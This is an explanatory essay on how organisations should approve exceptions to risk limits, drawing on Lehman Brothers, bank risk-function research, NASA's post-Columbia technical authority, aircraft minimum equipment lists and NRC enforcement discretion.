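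In the second form, two people sign, but the reviewer reports to the requester. Suppose the head of trading decides the risk officer's bonus and next promotion. The risk officer may sign despite knowing that the bond desk should buy only half the block. The OCC guidelines try to prevent this by keeping front-line executives from overseeing the risk function. But the chief executive, who is one level above the chief risk officer, may also want a deal to go ahead. The guidelines therefore require the risk function to tell the board, or its risk committee, about significant cases in which its view of a risk differs from the chief executive's. Junior staff need the same protection, because a chief risk officer's direct access to the board is little help to a risk officer who sits among the traders and depends on their goodwill.

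In the third form, the executive who set a limit waives it for a project of their own. The head of trading might divide the division's $60m among its desks, reserve $15m for a portfolio he manages himself, and then allow that portfolio to reach $18m. He had the authority to set the $15m limit, but it was supposed to restrain him, and he waived it when it began to do so.

The fourth form can occur even when every approver is independent. If the bond desk supplies the only measurement of its exposure, the chief risk officer has to take the $12m figure on trust. The figure also determines who approves the request. If the true VaR is $14m, the excess is 40% and the board's risk committee should decide, so a desk that understates its risk makes its request more attractive and also gets a more junior approver. Under the OCC guidelines, front-line units monitor compliance with their own limits and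 report to the risk function at least quarterly. The risk function monitors those limits itself when the level and type of risk make this necessary. A request to exceed a limit is a good reason for such monitoring, and the risk function should calculate the exposure itself from the desk's positions.

An organisation can look for all four forms by asking what would happen if the approver refused. Someone else should decide if the approver would lose a bonus, a promotion or a favourite project. If the approver would have no information to justify refusing, the problem is the measurement.

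### Lehman Brothers

Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, filed for bankruptcy in September 2008. The court appointed a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to investigate why the bank had failed and whether anyone might be liable. His report, published in March 2010, describes how Lehman's senior managers handled limits on a strategy they had chosen themselves.

Lehman had mostly made its money by arranging loans and property deals and then selling them to investors. From 2006 it kept more of these investments for itself, hoping they would gain value. It went on expanding in 2007 as the American mortgage market weakened, partly because its managers saw a chance to gain ground while competitors pulled back. Many of the new investments were in commercial property and loans for company takeovers, which were hard to sell quickly.

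#### The risk appetite limit

Lehman used "risk appetite" to mean a single estimate of how much it was prepared to lose in a year across its main types of risk. It compared its current exposure with a firmwide limit on this figure. It raised the limit three times between December 2006 and December 2007.

| Limit | Rise from the previous limit | Rise from the original $2.3bn |
|---|---|---|
| $3.3bn | 43% | 43% |
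| $3.5bn | 6% | 52% |
| $4.0bn | 14% | 74% |

These were changes to the limit, not temporary exceptions, but they show why it matters which limit a rise is measured from. If each rise is measured from the previous limit, the illustrative ladder would have let a risk officer approve the second and the chief risk officer approve the third. If they are measured from $2.3bn, all three would have needed approval from the board's risk committee. The higher limits may have been reasonable, since a growing firm can usually afford to lose more. But Lehman was also moving into assets that it would struggle to sell in a crisis, which would have been a reason for more caution.

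Between May and August 2007, Lehman also left some of its largest risks out of the figure it compared with the limit. The main omission was a $2.3bn commitment to the purchase of Archstone, which owned apartment buildings. Lehman would have been over its limit if it had included this commitment promptly. These omissions resemble the fourth form of self-approval, because anyone who relied on the reported figure would have seen no excess to approve.

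#### The limit on single transactions

Lehman had a separate limit for individual takeover loans, so that one bad deal could not do too much damage. It capped the size of each loan at $3.6bn and the estimated loss at $250m. Valukas found that Lehman made about 30 commitments that exceeded the loss cap and five that exceeded the size cap. On 24 of its largest deals, it committed roughly $10bn more in total than the limit allowed.

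One or two such deals might have been sensible exceptions, but with 30 of them, the limit no longer affected which deals Lehman made. Senior managers wanted the takeover business to grow, and the limit would have made Lehman turn down or share some of the largest deals in the market.

#### The chief risk officer

Lehman's chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, opposed parts of this expansion. So did Michael Gelband, who ran the division that traded bonds and loans. Gelband left in the spring of 2007. In September Lehman announced that its chief financial officer, Christopher O'Meara, would take over Antoncic's job, and she moved to a role in government relations.

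The people whose plans Lehman's chief risk officer questioned could decide whether she kept her job, which is the second form of self-approval. A bank can have good reasons to replace a chief risk officer, and her disagreements with colleagues don't prove that she was right about every deal. Under the OCC guidelines, which didn't exist in 2007, the board or its risk committee would have had to approve her removal. Under the Basel principles, also written later, Lehman would have been expected to discuss it with its supervisor.

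#### Whether the executives broke their legal duties

Valukas found no "colorable" claims against Lehman's executives over their decisions to take more risk and exceed the limits. A colorable claim is one with enough credible evidence to be worth taking to court. Lehman was incorporated in Delaware, where courts apply the business judgment rule. Under this rule, a court will not usually punish executives for a decision that turned out badly if they were reasonably informed, acted in good faith and had no personal conflict of interest. The limits were Lehman's own policies, not legal restrictions, so exceeding them did not by itself break the law. Valukas did find colorable claims against the chief executive and three finance chiefs over a separate matter, the use of an accounting technique that made Lehman's debts look smaller.

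### Whether the owner of a limit may waive it

Valukas's conclusion somewhat supports the view that whoever owns a limit may waive it. If Lehman's managers were entitled to raise the firmwide limit permanently, it seems odd that they could not exceed it for one deal. They also knew why they had set it and what they hoped to gain by exceeding it. Requiring someone else's consent can also make it unclear who is responsible, because each person can later say they relied on the other.

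The business judgment rule concerns legal liability. Courts give executives wide discretion because judges are poorly placed to run companies, and because executives who feared a lawsuit after every loss would take too few risks. Neither reason implies that executives are a good check on their own plans when they decide whether to waive a limit, so a board can reasonably require more than the law does.

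A one-off waiver also gets less scrutiny than a permanent increase, so the two are less comparable than they seem. To raise a limit permanently, managers normally have to explain why the business needs more room, compare that need with other uses of the bank's risk appetite, and show the new figure in later reports. They can skip all of this when they waive the limit for one deal while the client is waiting. If they can do so 30 times, they have in effect raised the limit permanently without having to justify it.

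Whether someone can safely waive a limit depends more on whom the limit restrains than on who set it. When the chief risk officer sets a $10m limit for the bond desk, they can waive it safely enough, because the limit restrains the traders and the chief risk officer gains nothing from the trade. The people who set Lehman's firmwide limit were also pursuing the strategy it was meant to contain. A waiver of that kind of limit should come from the board, which is supposed to look after the shareholders who would bear the loss. The board should see the exposure as the risk function measures it, and the chief risk officer should be able to report to the board without the chief executive's approval.

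The board has to approve exceptions to its own limits, because nobody inside the bank is senior to it. The OCC guidelines call for at least two directors who have not worked for the bank or its parent company in the previous three years. These directors are better placed than executives to object. Any further check has to come from outside the bank, from a supervisor or from shareholders who know that the board has exceeded its own limit.

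## Does an exception need independent review?

Independent reviewers examine a request for an exception before it is approved. They gain nothing from the exception and don't report to anyone who does. Their review takes time and money. They also usually know less about a trade than the people who want to make it, so they may not improve the decision. Researchers have tested independent review in ordinary lending, where banks make thousands of similar decisions and can count the loans that go bad. There seem to be no comparable data on one-off exceptions to large limits, so the case for reviewing those depends partly on accident investigations and on arithmetic.

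### A bank that reviewed some of its mortgages

The most direct evidence comes from *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014), a study of mortgage applications at a large European bank. The bank paid its loan officers according to how much they lent. Its system used details the officer entered about the borrower and the home to calculate a credit rating, from 1 (best) to 12, and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. The officer could approve safer applications alone, but riskier ones also needed approval from a risk manager, who earned a fixed salary and would take the blame if too many borrowers defaulted. The risk managers all worked in one city and never spoke to borrowers. They read the documents, questioned the loan officer by phone or email, and usually decided within a day or two.

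Until April 2009 the risk managers reviewed only loans for more than the home was worth. In May the bank extended the requirement to some smaller loans to borrowers with weaker ratings. Among loans for 90 to 100% of the home's value, borrowers rated 5 still needed no review, but borrowers rated 6 now did. These are the shares that defaulted within two years:

| Rating | Applied before May 2009 | Applied from May 2009 |
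|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.36% (no review) | 4.36% (no review) |
| 6 | 14.15% (no review) | 2.54% (review) |

Defaults fell in both groups as the economy improved. But borrowers rated 6, the worse rating, defaulted more often than those rated 5 until risk managers began reviewing their applications, and less often afterward.

Berg tested this more formally on 76,372 applications from February 2008 to September 2011, of which 8,512 needed review. He first compared the change in defaults among loans that became subject to review with the change among loans that did not. Review cut the odds of default by about 59%. (The odds are defaults divided by non-defaults, which is close to the default rate when defaults are rare.) He then compared borrowers just on either side of the rating cutoff after May 2009, and found a reduction of 66%, or about 2.8 percentage points. Loan officers could have distorted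 this comparison by changing their entries to avoid a review, but the effect was only slightly smaller when Berg used their original entries. The published version, *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg 2015), also puts the reduction in defaults at more than 50%.

The risk managers approved about 80% of the applications they saw, so part of the effect may have come from loan officers preparing better applications because they knew someone would check. In a presentation of the study, Berg compared risk managers to the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood. Few candidates failed, but the prospect of opposition discouraged weak proposals. Discussing the paper in *Session on "Risk Management"*, DeYoung (2014) called the results large and very robust but wanted to know more about what explained them. Berg's preferred explanation is that risk managers and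 loan officers have different incentives. Review helped as much when loan officers were experienced as when they were inexperienced, which suggests that the risk managers weren't simply better at the job. This test is indirect because Berg did not measure the risk managers' experience.

Review can reduce defaults without raising profits, because reviewers also turn away people who would have repaid. A rough formula in the paper implies that rejected applicants would have defaulted four times as often as approved ones, or about 10% of the time over two years. The bank expected to recover about 69% of a reviewed loan after a default, so defaults on the rejected loans would have cost it roughly 1.5% a year, more than the typical margin of about 1%. Rejecting them was probably right on average, but the benefit was small.

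All this is good evidence for reviewing routine loans near a cutoff, but it applies less well to an exception for the bond desk. The average reviewed application was for €139,000, so the bank could afford mistakes, and within two years it knew which loans had gone wrong. A risk officer who sees three large exceptions a year gets very little practice and can't tell afterwards whether an approval was sound or lucky. The conflict of interest is similar, though, because a desk head whose bonus depends on a trade has at least as much reason to play down its risks as a loan officer has with a mortgage.

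### Risk functions across whole banks

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013) compares banks with stronger and weaker risk functions. It uses a six-part index to score 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. Four components concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank has one, whether that person is an executive officer, whether they are among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two are whether any independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance, and whether the committee meets more often than average. The components are weighted so that the index captures as much as possible of what they have in common.

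The researchers measured each bank's risk of large losses by its average share-price fall on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which was 4.7% for a typical bank. From 1995 to 2010, a rise of one standard deviation in the index was associated with a 5.4% reduction in this figure when they compared different banks, and a 13.2% reduction when they followed the same bank over time. The larger reduction would take a 4.7% fall to about 4.1%. Banks with stronger risk functions before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans in 2007 and 2008.

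A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and pay its chief risk officer well, without the second causing the first. Following the same bank over time removes permanent differences between banks, but a bank that becomes more cautious after a scare might cut its risks and strengthen its controls at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli consider these explanations very hard to separate, though their further tests suggest changes in caution cannot account for the whole result.

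The Dodd-Frank Act, an American law passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, created something closer to an experiment. It required listed banks with at least $10bn in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50bn to have a chief risk officer as well. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that already complied, and found no reduction in risk (*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, 2019). They later extended the data to 2018 and ran 120 versions of the analysis (*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023). Risk was significantly lower in 3% of the versions, significantly higher in 14%, and not significantly different in the rest.

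These findings conflict less than they seem to. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much standing the risk function had, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured whether it existed. A bank can satisfy the law by appointing a chief risk officer whom nobody has to listen to. The newest study is consistent with this. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) found no fall in risk at banks that Dodd-Frank forced to create a committee. Banks that had set one up voluntarily had lower risk, especially if its members had more risk expertise. But banks that choose to have an expert committee may be more careful anyway, so I put more weight on the finding about compulsory committees.

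Lower risk may also be the wrong way to judge whether review works. In a 2022 version of their paper, Stulz and colleagues argued that a board with more confidence in its risk measures might sensibly take more risk. Similarly, a good reviewer should sometimes approve an exception that the bank would otherwise have refused because it didn't understand the risk. None of these studies had data on individual exceptions. Their risk measures mostly reflect the whole bank's business, so one reckless approval might not affect them until it led to a loss.

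### Columbia and the technical authority

The case for independent review of rare, dangerous exceptions draws heavily on the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. During its launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The damaged wing failed when Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. In its main report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam.

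The shuttle's design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could damage the spacecraft, but foam had come off on many earlier flights. In October 2002, a large piece fell from the same part of the tank that later shed foam on Columbia's last flight. The shuttle programme asked engineers to find the cause, but eventually set their deadline for after Columbia's flight and kept launching. The managers who controlled the technical requirements and the waivers to them were also responsible for the budget and schedule, and were under pressure to finish a stage of the International Space Station by February 2004. The programme had identified 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and its crew, and had waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

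NASA had safety staff, but they depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding, and investigators found them largely passive in meetings during Columbia's last flight. Engineers who were worried about the shuttle's wing asked for photographs of it in orbit, but managers refused. The engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the burden of proof should have been on the managers.

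The investigators recommended an independent engineering authority that would be responsible for technical requirements and "all waivers to them". It would also decide which events counted as anomalies. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. These broad powers would stop managers from avoiding the waiver process, as a trading desk might avoid asking for an exception. If the authority controlled only waivers, a programme manager who expected a refusal could rewrite the requirement or classify a foam strike as normal instead of asking for a waiver. The investigators cited the US Navy's nuclear reactor and submarine safety programmes as examples of this kind of independence.

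NASA first gave the authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to senior engineers across the agency. It soon replaced this with a system that runs through the directors of its centres, with separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. Programmes do not fund these authorities. A programme manager needs a technical authority's agreement to depart from a requirement it owns. If the departure puts people at risk, those people or their representatives must consent, and the manager must formally accept the risk. Disagreements can go up to the head of NASA. This system is less independent than the one the investigators proposed, because centre directors also want their centres' projects to succeed, but engineers at the centres know the hardware better than a separate office in Washington would.

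NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery in 2006 until engineers had redesigned another part of the tank's foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that the foam mainly threatened the shuttle rather than the crew, who could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The two officials recorded their objections but did not appeal, and Discovery returned safely. One safe flight can't show that Griffin was right, and a technical authority with sole power over waivers might have stopped the launch. But Griffin knew what his reviewers thought, and he had to take responsibility for overruling them.

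After losing Columbia, NASA flew the shuttle until 2011 without another fatal accident. We cannot attribute this to the technical authority, because NASA also changed the tank, filmed launches more closely and had crews inspect the shuttle in orbit. The Columbia case shows how a programme that grants its own waivers can overlook a danger, but we cannot use it to estimate how many accidents an independent reviewer would prevent.

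### What review is worth

A simple example shows when a reviewer is worth paying for. Suppose that a bank gains $2m from an exception if the request is sound and loses $60m if it is bad, and that 5% of requests are bad. The average result for each request is:

(share sound × share of those approved × gain) − (share bad × share of those approved × loss) − cost of review

If an independent reviewer costs $0.1m per request and stops 60% of bad requests and 10% of sound ones, this comes to:

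(0.95 × 0.90 × $2m) − (0.05 × 0.40 × $60m) − $0.1m = $0.41m

The table compares this with three other arrangements. All of the figures are invented.

| Arrangement | Bad requests stopped | Sound requests stopped | Cost of review | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0% | 0% | None | −$1.10m |
| Self-review | 20% | 2% | None | −$0.54m |
| Independent review | 60% | 10% | $0.1m | +$0.41m |
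| Independent review using only the requester's data | 20% | 10% | $0.1m | −$0.79m |

Self-review halves the loss, but the bank could do better by refusing every request, which would produce no gain or loss. Under these assumptions, exceptions are worth allowing only if an independent reviewer stops at least 46% of the bad ones.

A reviewer who relies on the requester's data is worse than no independent reviewer. The bank pays for the review and loses more sound requests, but catches no more bad ones than the desk would have caught on its own. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, by Berg, Puri and Rocholl, shows that this danger is realistic. It examines lending decisions based only on data that loan officers entered. The officers, whose pay depended on volume, increasingly re-entered the data until an application passed the cutoff, and loans that had taken more attempts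 were more likely to default. In Berg's mortgage study, the risk managers could check what was behind the entries. They rejected one application after finding that the loan officer had counted the rent from the applicant's other flat twice.

The result also depends on how common bad requests are. If only 1% of requests are bad, self-review averages $1.46m and independent review $1.44m, so the reviewer is no longer quite worth the cost. A bank that handles a few large exceptions a year can't tell from its record whether the rate is 1% or 5%, because it would probably see no bad requests either way. An unnecessary reviewer costs the bank only $0.02m per request, while going without a necessary one costs $0.95m, so it should lean towards review when the possible loss is this large.

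### Objections to independent review

A careful reviewer can spot a flaw that is visible in the documents, even if they know less than the person making the request. The risk managers in Berg's study had never met the borrowers, but they still reduced defaults. They could see, for example, that a couple buying a run-down house had no money to repair it. Many traders would say that someone outside the desk knows too little about its trades to judge them. Independent review does work less well when a decision depends on specialist knowledge, such as how a foam strike affects a shuttle's wing or how a credit derivative behaves when nobody wants to buy it. Reviewers of those requests need training in the subject, and they should be able to call in an expert who has no stake in the answer.

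Delay can make a sound request worthless. The bond desk's client wants to sell on Thursday, so a review that ends on Friday has the same effect as a refusal. In the example above, though, independent review would stay profitable even if delay made the bank lose another fifth of its sound requests, because stopping one bad request saves as much as the bank would gain from 30 sound ones. Berg's risk managers took a day or two, which suggests that a review of a familiar kind of request can be quick. Delay is a more serious problem where waiting is dangerous, as when a reactor needs a repair. The organisation then needs a qualified reviewer on call who knows the plant well enough to decide within hours.

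Reviewers may also come to share the desk's view. At Berg's bank, each loan officer always dealt with the same risk manager, which helped the manager learn whose word to trust but could also make refusing awkward. Some reviewers share the desk's aims from the start. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin, 2017), a study led by the sociologist Kim Pernell, examines why many banks bought more complex derivatives after they appointed chief risk officers. One explanation it offers is that the new officers wanted to maximise returns relative to risk, and derivatives seemed to do that. *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (Bank Director, 2012) notes that JPMorgan had a chief risk officer and a board risk committee at the time of its 2012 losses. Credit Suisse also had a risk function when it lost billions on the investment firm Archegos in 2021.

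These failures are a reason to protect reviewers better, since self-review has the same weakness, only worse. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, cited by Balasubramanyan and colleagues, found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had higher share returns in 2007 and 2008, while having a risk committee made no difference. A bank can also rotate its reviewers and ask a second person to recheck some approvals. It shouldn't judge reviewers by how often they refuse, since Berg's risk managers approved four applications in five and were still useful.

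I find the last objection the hardest to answer. A desk head who knows that someone else will check a request may check it less carefully herself. Pernell and her co-authors suggest that appointing chief risk officers led the managers of banks' trading desks to police themselves less. Berg mentions laboratory experiments by Falk and Kosfeld in which people made less effort when they felt controlled, and a study of small-business lending in which loan officers responded to internal controls by exaggerating borrowers' strengths.

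A small increase in carelessness among the desks could cancel the benefit of review. If the share of bad requests in the example rose from 5% to 6.6%, the average result of independent review would fall from $0.41m to zero. At 8.7%, independent review would be no better than self-review by careful desks. In Berg's mortgage data, defaults fell despite any such carelessness, so it was too small to outweigh the benefits. Nobody has measured this effect for large exceptions. A bank can limit carelessness by counting losses on an approved exception against the desk that requested it, so that approval doesn't protect the desk head's bonus. NASA's rule that the programme manager must formally accept a risk, even after the technical authority has agreed, serves the same purpose.

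### Choosing the reviewer

People in several roles outside the desk could review its request, and they differ in what they know and how freely they can refuse it.

| Reviewer | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague, such as the head of another desk | Understands the trade and can answer quickly | May want the same favour next month | Small, short exceptions that are easy to reverse |
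| The risk function | Can measure the exposure itself and compare it with other requests | May depend on the goodwill of the business | Most exceptions |
| A board committee | Can overrule the chief executive | Meets rarely and depends on what staff tell it | Exceptions that could seriously harm the bank, or that serve the executives' own plans |
| An outsider, such as an engineering firm | Has no career or bonus at stake in the organisation | Costs more, needs time to learn the facts, and may want to be hired again | Exceptions to the board's own limits, or technical risks that nobody independent inside can judge |

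Two desk heads who regularly sign each other's requests are not independent, so a colleague's review is a second opinion. A second opinion can be enough when the stakes are low. The $0.1m review in the example would not pay for itself if the gain and loss were both less than about a fifth as large (about $0.4m and $12m). Below that size, a bank needs a cheaper check, such as an hour of the desk risk officer's time, or should refuse the exception.

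The risk function is the natural reviewer for requests like the bond desk's, provided it independently measures the exposure and is free to refuse.

A board committee has more power but much less time. The committees in Ellul and Yerramilli's data met five or six times a year on average. Stulz and colleagues concluded from interviews with committee chairs that the committees monitor actively rather than just approving what management proposes, but that tasks required by regulators limit how much monitoring they can do. They are therefore poorly suited to reviewing every 15% increase. When a committee does review an exception, it needs the risk function's written recommendation so that it isn't relying only on the requester's data.

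Outside review makes most sense when the possible harm is severe and everyone inside the organisation has a reason to want the exception approved. Some AI developers ask outsiders to review reports on their models' risks for the same reasons. Reviewers need access to the underlying data and to the staff who disagree with the request. The organisation should also agree in advance who will read the findings, so that the person who wants the exception can't keep unfavourable ones from the board.

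## Setting the size, duration and conditions of an exception

An approver who agrees to an exception must also set its size, duration and conditions. The head of the bond desk wants her $10m VaR limit raised to $12m while her traders sell a client's bonds. If the chief risk officer replies only "approved", people may later disagree about whether that covered a VaR of $12.5m, or whether the desk could stay at $12m after selling the bonds. A clear approval has six terms.

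| Term | For the bond desk | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum excess | VaR of up to $12m, for this client's bonds only | The desk uses the approval for other trades |
| Expiry date | The end of the tenth day | The increase becomes permanent without anyone deciding that it should |
| Compensating controls | Keep a hedge against falling bond prices and buy no similar bonds | The bank carries more risk than it needs to |
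| Events that end it early | A $3m loss on the bonds, or the main buyer withdrawing | The desk keeps its permission after the reasons for it have gone |
| Person responsible | The head of the desk, with a named deputy | Everyone assumes that someone else is selling the bonds |
| Automatic return | The monitoring system restores the $10m limit at expiry | The higher limit stays until someone remembers to lower it |

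The exception has to limit the size of the trade as well as the VaR. Otherwise, if markets became calmer and the desk's VaR fell from $12m to $9.6m, the traders would have $2.4m of room for bonds unrelated to the client.

An expiry date works better than an event alone. If a limit increase lasts "until the desk has sold the bonds", the desk controls when it ends, and the bonds that take longest to sell may be the riskiest. An approver can use both, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC (2026), did when it let the owner of a closed reactor at the Dresden plant in Illinois postpone dismantling it. The deadline is 20 years after the first of the site's two working reactors closes, and no later than 2071.

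A compensating control is an extra safeguard that the desk must keep in place while the exception is open. It should make a loss smaller or less likely. A daily report to the chief risk officer does this only if someone acts on it.

The approver should also say what happens if the exception ends early. An order to sell everything at once could cause the kind of forced sale the bank wanted to avoid. If the main buyer withdraws, the desk could instead stop buying immediately and, by the next morning, give the risk officer a new plan for selling the bonds.

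Exposure doesn't automatically fall when the old limit returns. A desk whose VaR is still $12m on the eleventh day is in breach, like any other desk over its limit. The approver can make this less likely by lowering the limit in steps, for example from $12m for the first five days to $11m for the next five. A desk that is selling too slowly will then have to explain why halfway through.

### The aircraft minimum equipment list

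Airlines set most of these terms before anything goes wrong. An aircraft's equipment normally has to work before takeoff, but it makes little sense to ground a plane that will fly only in daylight because its landing light is broken. An airline can therefore fly with certain broken items under a minimum equipment list (MEL), which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, approves in advance. The main guidance is the FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023).

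The manufacturer proposes a master list for each type of aircraft, and a board of FAA specialists and inspectors develops it. Anyone who wants to add an item must explain what would happen if the next most critical part also failed, how much extra work the crew would have, and whether the crew would need the item in an emergency. Each airline then writes its own list, which can be stricter than the master list but not more lenient. Anything that affects airworthiness and isn't on the airline's list must work.

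Each listed item has a repair category that sets how long the airline can put off fixing it. That period starts the day after the defect is recorded.

| Category | Time allowed for repair | Deadline for a defect recorded on 26 January | Extension the airline can approve itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Set separately for each item | Depends on the item | None |
| B | 3 days | End of 29 January | One, of up to 3 days |
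| C | 10 days | End of 5 February | One, of up to 10 days |
| D | 120 days | End of 26 May (25 May in a leap year) | None |

The list also gives the conditions for flying with each defect. An entry marked (M) requires a maintenance task before the flight, such as locking a faulty valve shut. An entry marked (O) requires the crew or the flight planners to do something differently. Other conditions restrict the flight itself. In one FAA example, a plane with a broken distance-measuring instrument has to stay below about 24,000 feet. Many of these compensating controls keep the plane out of situations where it would need the broken equipment.

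The airline has to complete this process before take-off. If a light fails while the plane is taxiing, the crew have to defer the repair under the list, which may mean going back for a mechanic. The flight manual covers faults that occur after take-off, but the airline must deal with them before the next flight.

An airline that extends a category B or C repair deadline should tell the FAA within 24 hours. It needs the FAA's approval for any further extension, and the FAA can take away the airline's right to approve its own extensions if the airline abuses that right. The airline must also say, by job title, who manages the list. Supervisors review how many repairs are outstanding on each aircraft, why any are late and when mechanics expect to finish them.

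Counting the defects on each aircraft matters because two defects that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. A list that treats items one at a time can't cover every combination, so the people releasing the flight have to consider how the defects interact and what else might fail during the flight.

### Nuclear enforcement discretion

An American nuclear reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which list the equipment that must be working and limit how long the reactor can run without it. If a pump fails and staff can't repair it in the time allowed, the operators may have to shut the reactor down. The NRC considers a reactor safest when it is running steadily at power or fully shut down, and moving between the two can add risk.

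If the repair needs only a little more time, the NRC can therefore issue a notice of enforcement discretion instead of insisting on a shutdown. The licence doesn't change, so the plant is still violating it, but the NRC agrees not to enforce that requirement for a set time. The procedure is in the NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023), part of its enforcement manual, and still seems to be in use. The NRC revised its broader enforcement policy in February 2026 without listing any change to these notices, and in May it began renewing its authority to collect the information that plants submit, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Paperwork for Nuclear Plant Mercy Rules* (2026).

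#### What the plant has to show

An operator can ask only if the problem was unexpected and could not reasonably have been avoided, and there is no time even for an emergency licence amendment. It can't use a notice for planned maintenance, to excuse a violation that has already happened, or to go beyond a safety limit. It also can't ask for something the NRC has already refused on technical grounds as a licence change. A separate rule lets operators depart from the specifications without asking when they must act immediately to protect the public.

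The request has to cover eight points:

1. Why a licence change won't work, why the plant could not have avoided the problem, and what it did if the same thing happened before.
2. Which requirement the plant will violate, and when the time allowed for repair runs out.
3. What caused the failure, and whether similar equipment could have the same fault.
4. The safety and security concerns, including other broken equipment, power supplies and the weather forecast.
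5. A repair timetable, including the tests afterwards, that the plant is very likely to meet.
6. The compensating actions that the plant has taken and will take.
7. Evidence that the exception will add no more than a minimal amount of radiological risk.
8. Confirmation that the plant's own safety reviewers have approved the request, and that a written version will follow within two working days.

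The third point matters because a reactor usually has backup equipment. If a pump failed through bad luck, the backup is probably fine, but if it failed because of a manufacturing fault, an identical backup might fail for the same reason. The plant would then have less protection than its operators think.

The plant must explain how each compensating action makes an accident less likely to start, backup equipment more likely to be available, or operators more likely to respond correctly. Examples include stopping other maintenance and posting staff to watch for fires.

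#### The risk calculation

The NRC combines the size and duration of the exception in one number, the added probability that the reactor core will be damaged while the exception is open:

added probability = (yearly rate of core damage with the equipment out − normal yearly rate) × length of the exception in years

Its guide figure is at most 5 in 10 million. Suppose a reactor normally has a core damage rate of 1 in 100,000 a year, and the failed pump raises this to 4 in 100,000. Over three days the added probability is:

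(0.00004 − 0.00001) × 3/365 ≈ 0.00000025

This is about 2.5 in 10 million, or half the guide figure. The plant would reach the guide figure after about six days, or about nine if its compensating actions lowered the rate with the pump out from 4 to 3 in 100,000. These rates are invented, but they show why an approver should set the size, duration and controls together.

A similar guide figure, ten times lower, applies to the probability of a large release of radioactive material before people nearby could evacuate. Neither figure is an automatic cutoff, and a plant can make a qualitative case instead. This is sensible because the estimates depend on assumptions that are hard to check in a few hours, such as how likely the backup pump is to share the fault.

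#### The decision and what follows

The NRC's staff estimate the risk themselves if they have time, and check the plant's claims against its records and equipment as far as they can. If the time allowed in the specifications runs out before the NRC decides, the plant must start to comply.

An approval specifies the requirement and how long the exception lasts, and it depends on the plant's information being correct. The NRC's manual is inconsistent about what counts as a long request. One passage calls for extra justification for requests beyond 72 hours, while others set the threshold at five days. The manual treats these time limits as guidelines, but says that requests for more than five days should be rare.

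The NRC can end the exception early for any reason, and must do so if later information no longer supports it. The plant then has six hours to say how it will return to compliance. If the plant needs a longer solution, the NRC can grant a short exception while it considers a licence change. It can extend that exception only before it expires and with written reasons. If the exception expires before the NRC has changed the licence, the old requirement applies again.

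An inspector follows up every notice the NRC grants. The NRC also normally takes enforcement action over any earlier violation that helped cause the problem, such as poor maintenance, even though it excused the violation that followed. This gives the plant a reason to avoid needing exceptions. It might also make some managers reluctant to ask for one, but they still have a strong incentive to ask because the alternative is often a costly shutdown.

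Plants now rarely use the procedure. The NRC's *NOEDs Issued to Power Reactor Licensees* lists 20 notices in 2003, five in 2024 and two in 2025, up to early December. It marks two requests since 2000 as denied, but this may understate how often the NRC is unwilling to grant a notice, because plants discuss problems informally first and may drop a weak request before making it. The decline may partly reflect newer licence terms that let some plants calculate a longer repair time from their current risk.

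### A cap on the total

Exceptions that are each sound can add up to too much risk, especially if the same event could make them all go wrong. American banking supervisors deal with this problem in property lending. A loan-to-value ratio is the size of a loan divided by the value of the property, so an $8.5m loan on a $10m building has a ratio of 85%. With a higher ratio, a smaller fall in property prices leaves the bank unable to recover its money.

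Supervisors set maximum loan-to-value ratios for different types of property in 1992, but a bank can exceed them for a borrower with other strengths. The guidelines tell banks to have procedures for reviewing and approving these loans (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023). According to the Federal Reserve, the bank has to justify the loan in writing, based on factors such as the borrower's credit score or debt-to-income ratio, and keep the justification in the loan's permanent file.

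The bank must also identify all such loans in its records and keep their total within 100% of its capital, the funds that absorb its losses. A Federal Reserve letter calls this total the "nonconforming basket". Within it, loans on property other than one- to four-family homes, such as commercial property, farms and apartment blocks, should not exceed 30% of capital.

Suppose that a bank has $500m of capital. Its caps are:

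- all exceptions: 100% × $500m = $500m
- non-residential exceptions: 30% × $500m = $150m

Suppose a bank can hold up to $500m of exceptions, of which no more than $150m can be non-residential. It already holds $140m of non-residential exceptions and $200m of residential ones. A developer with an excellent record asks for a $15m loan on an office building at a ratio above the limit. The loan would raise the bank's total to $355m, well below $500m, but would raise its non-residential total to $155m. The bank therefore can't make the loan without exceeding the non-residential cap by $5m, however sound the loan is.

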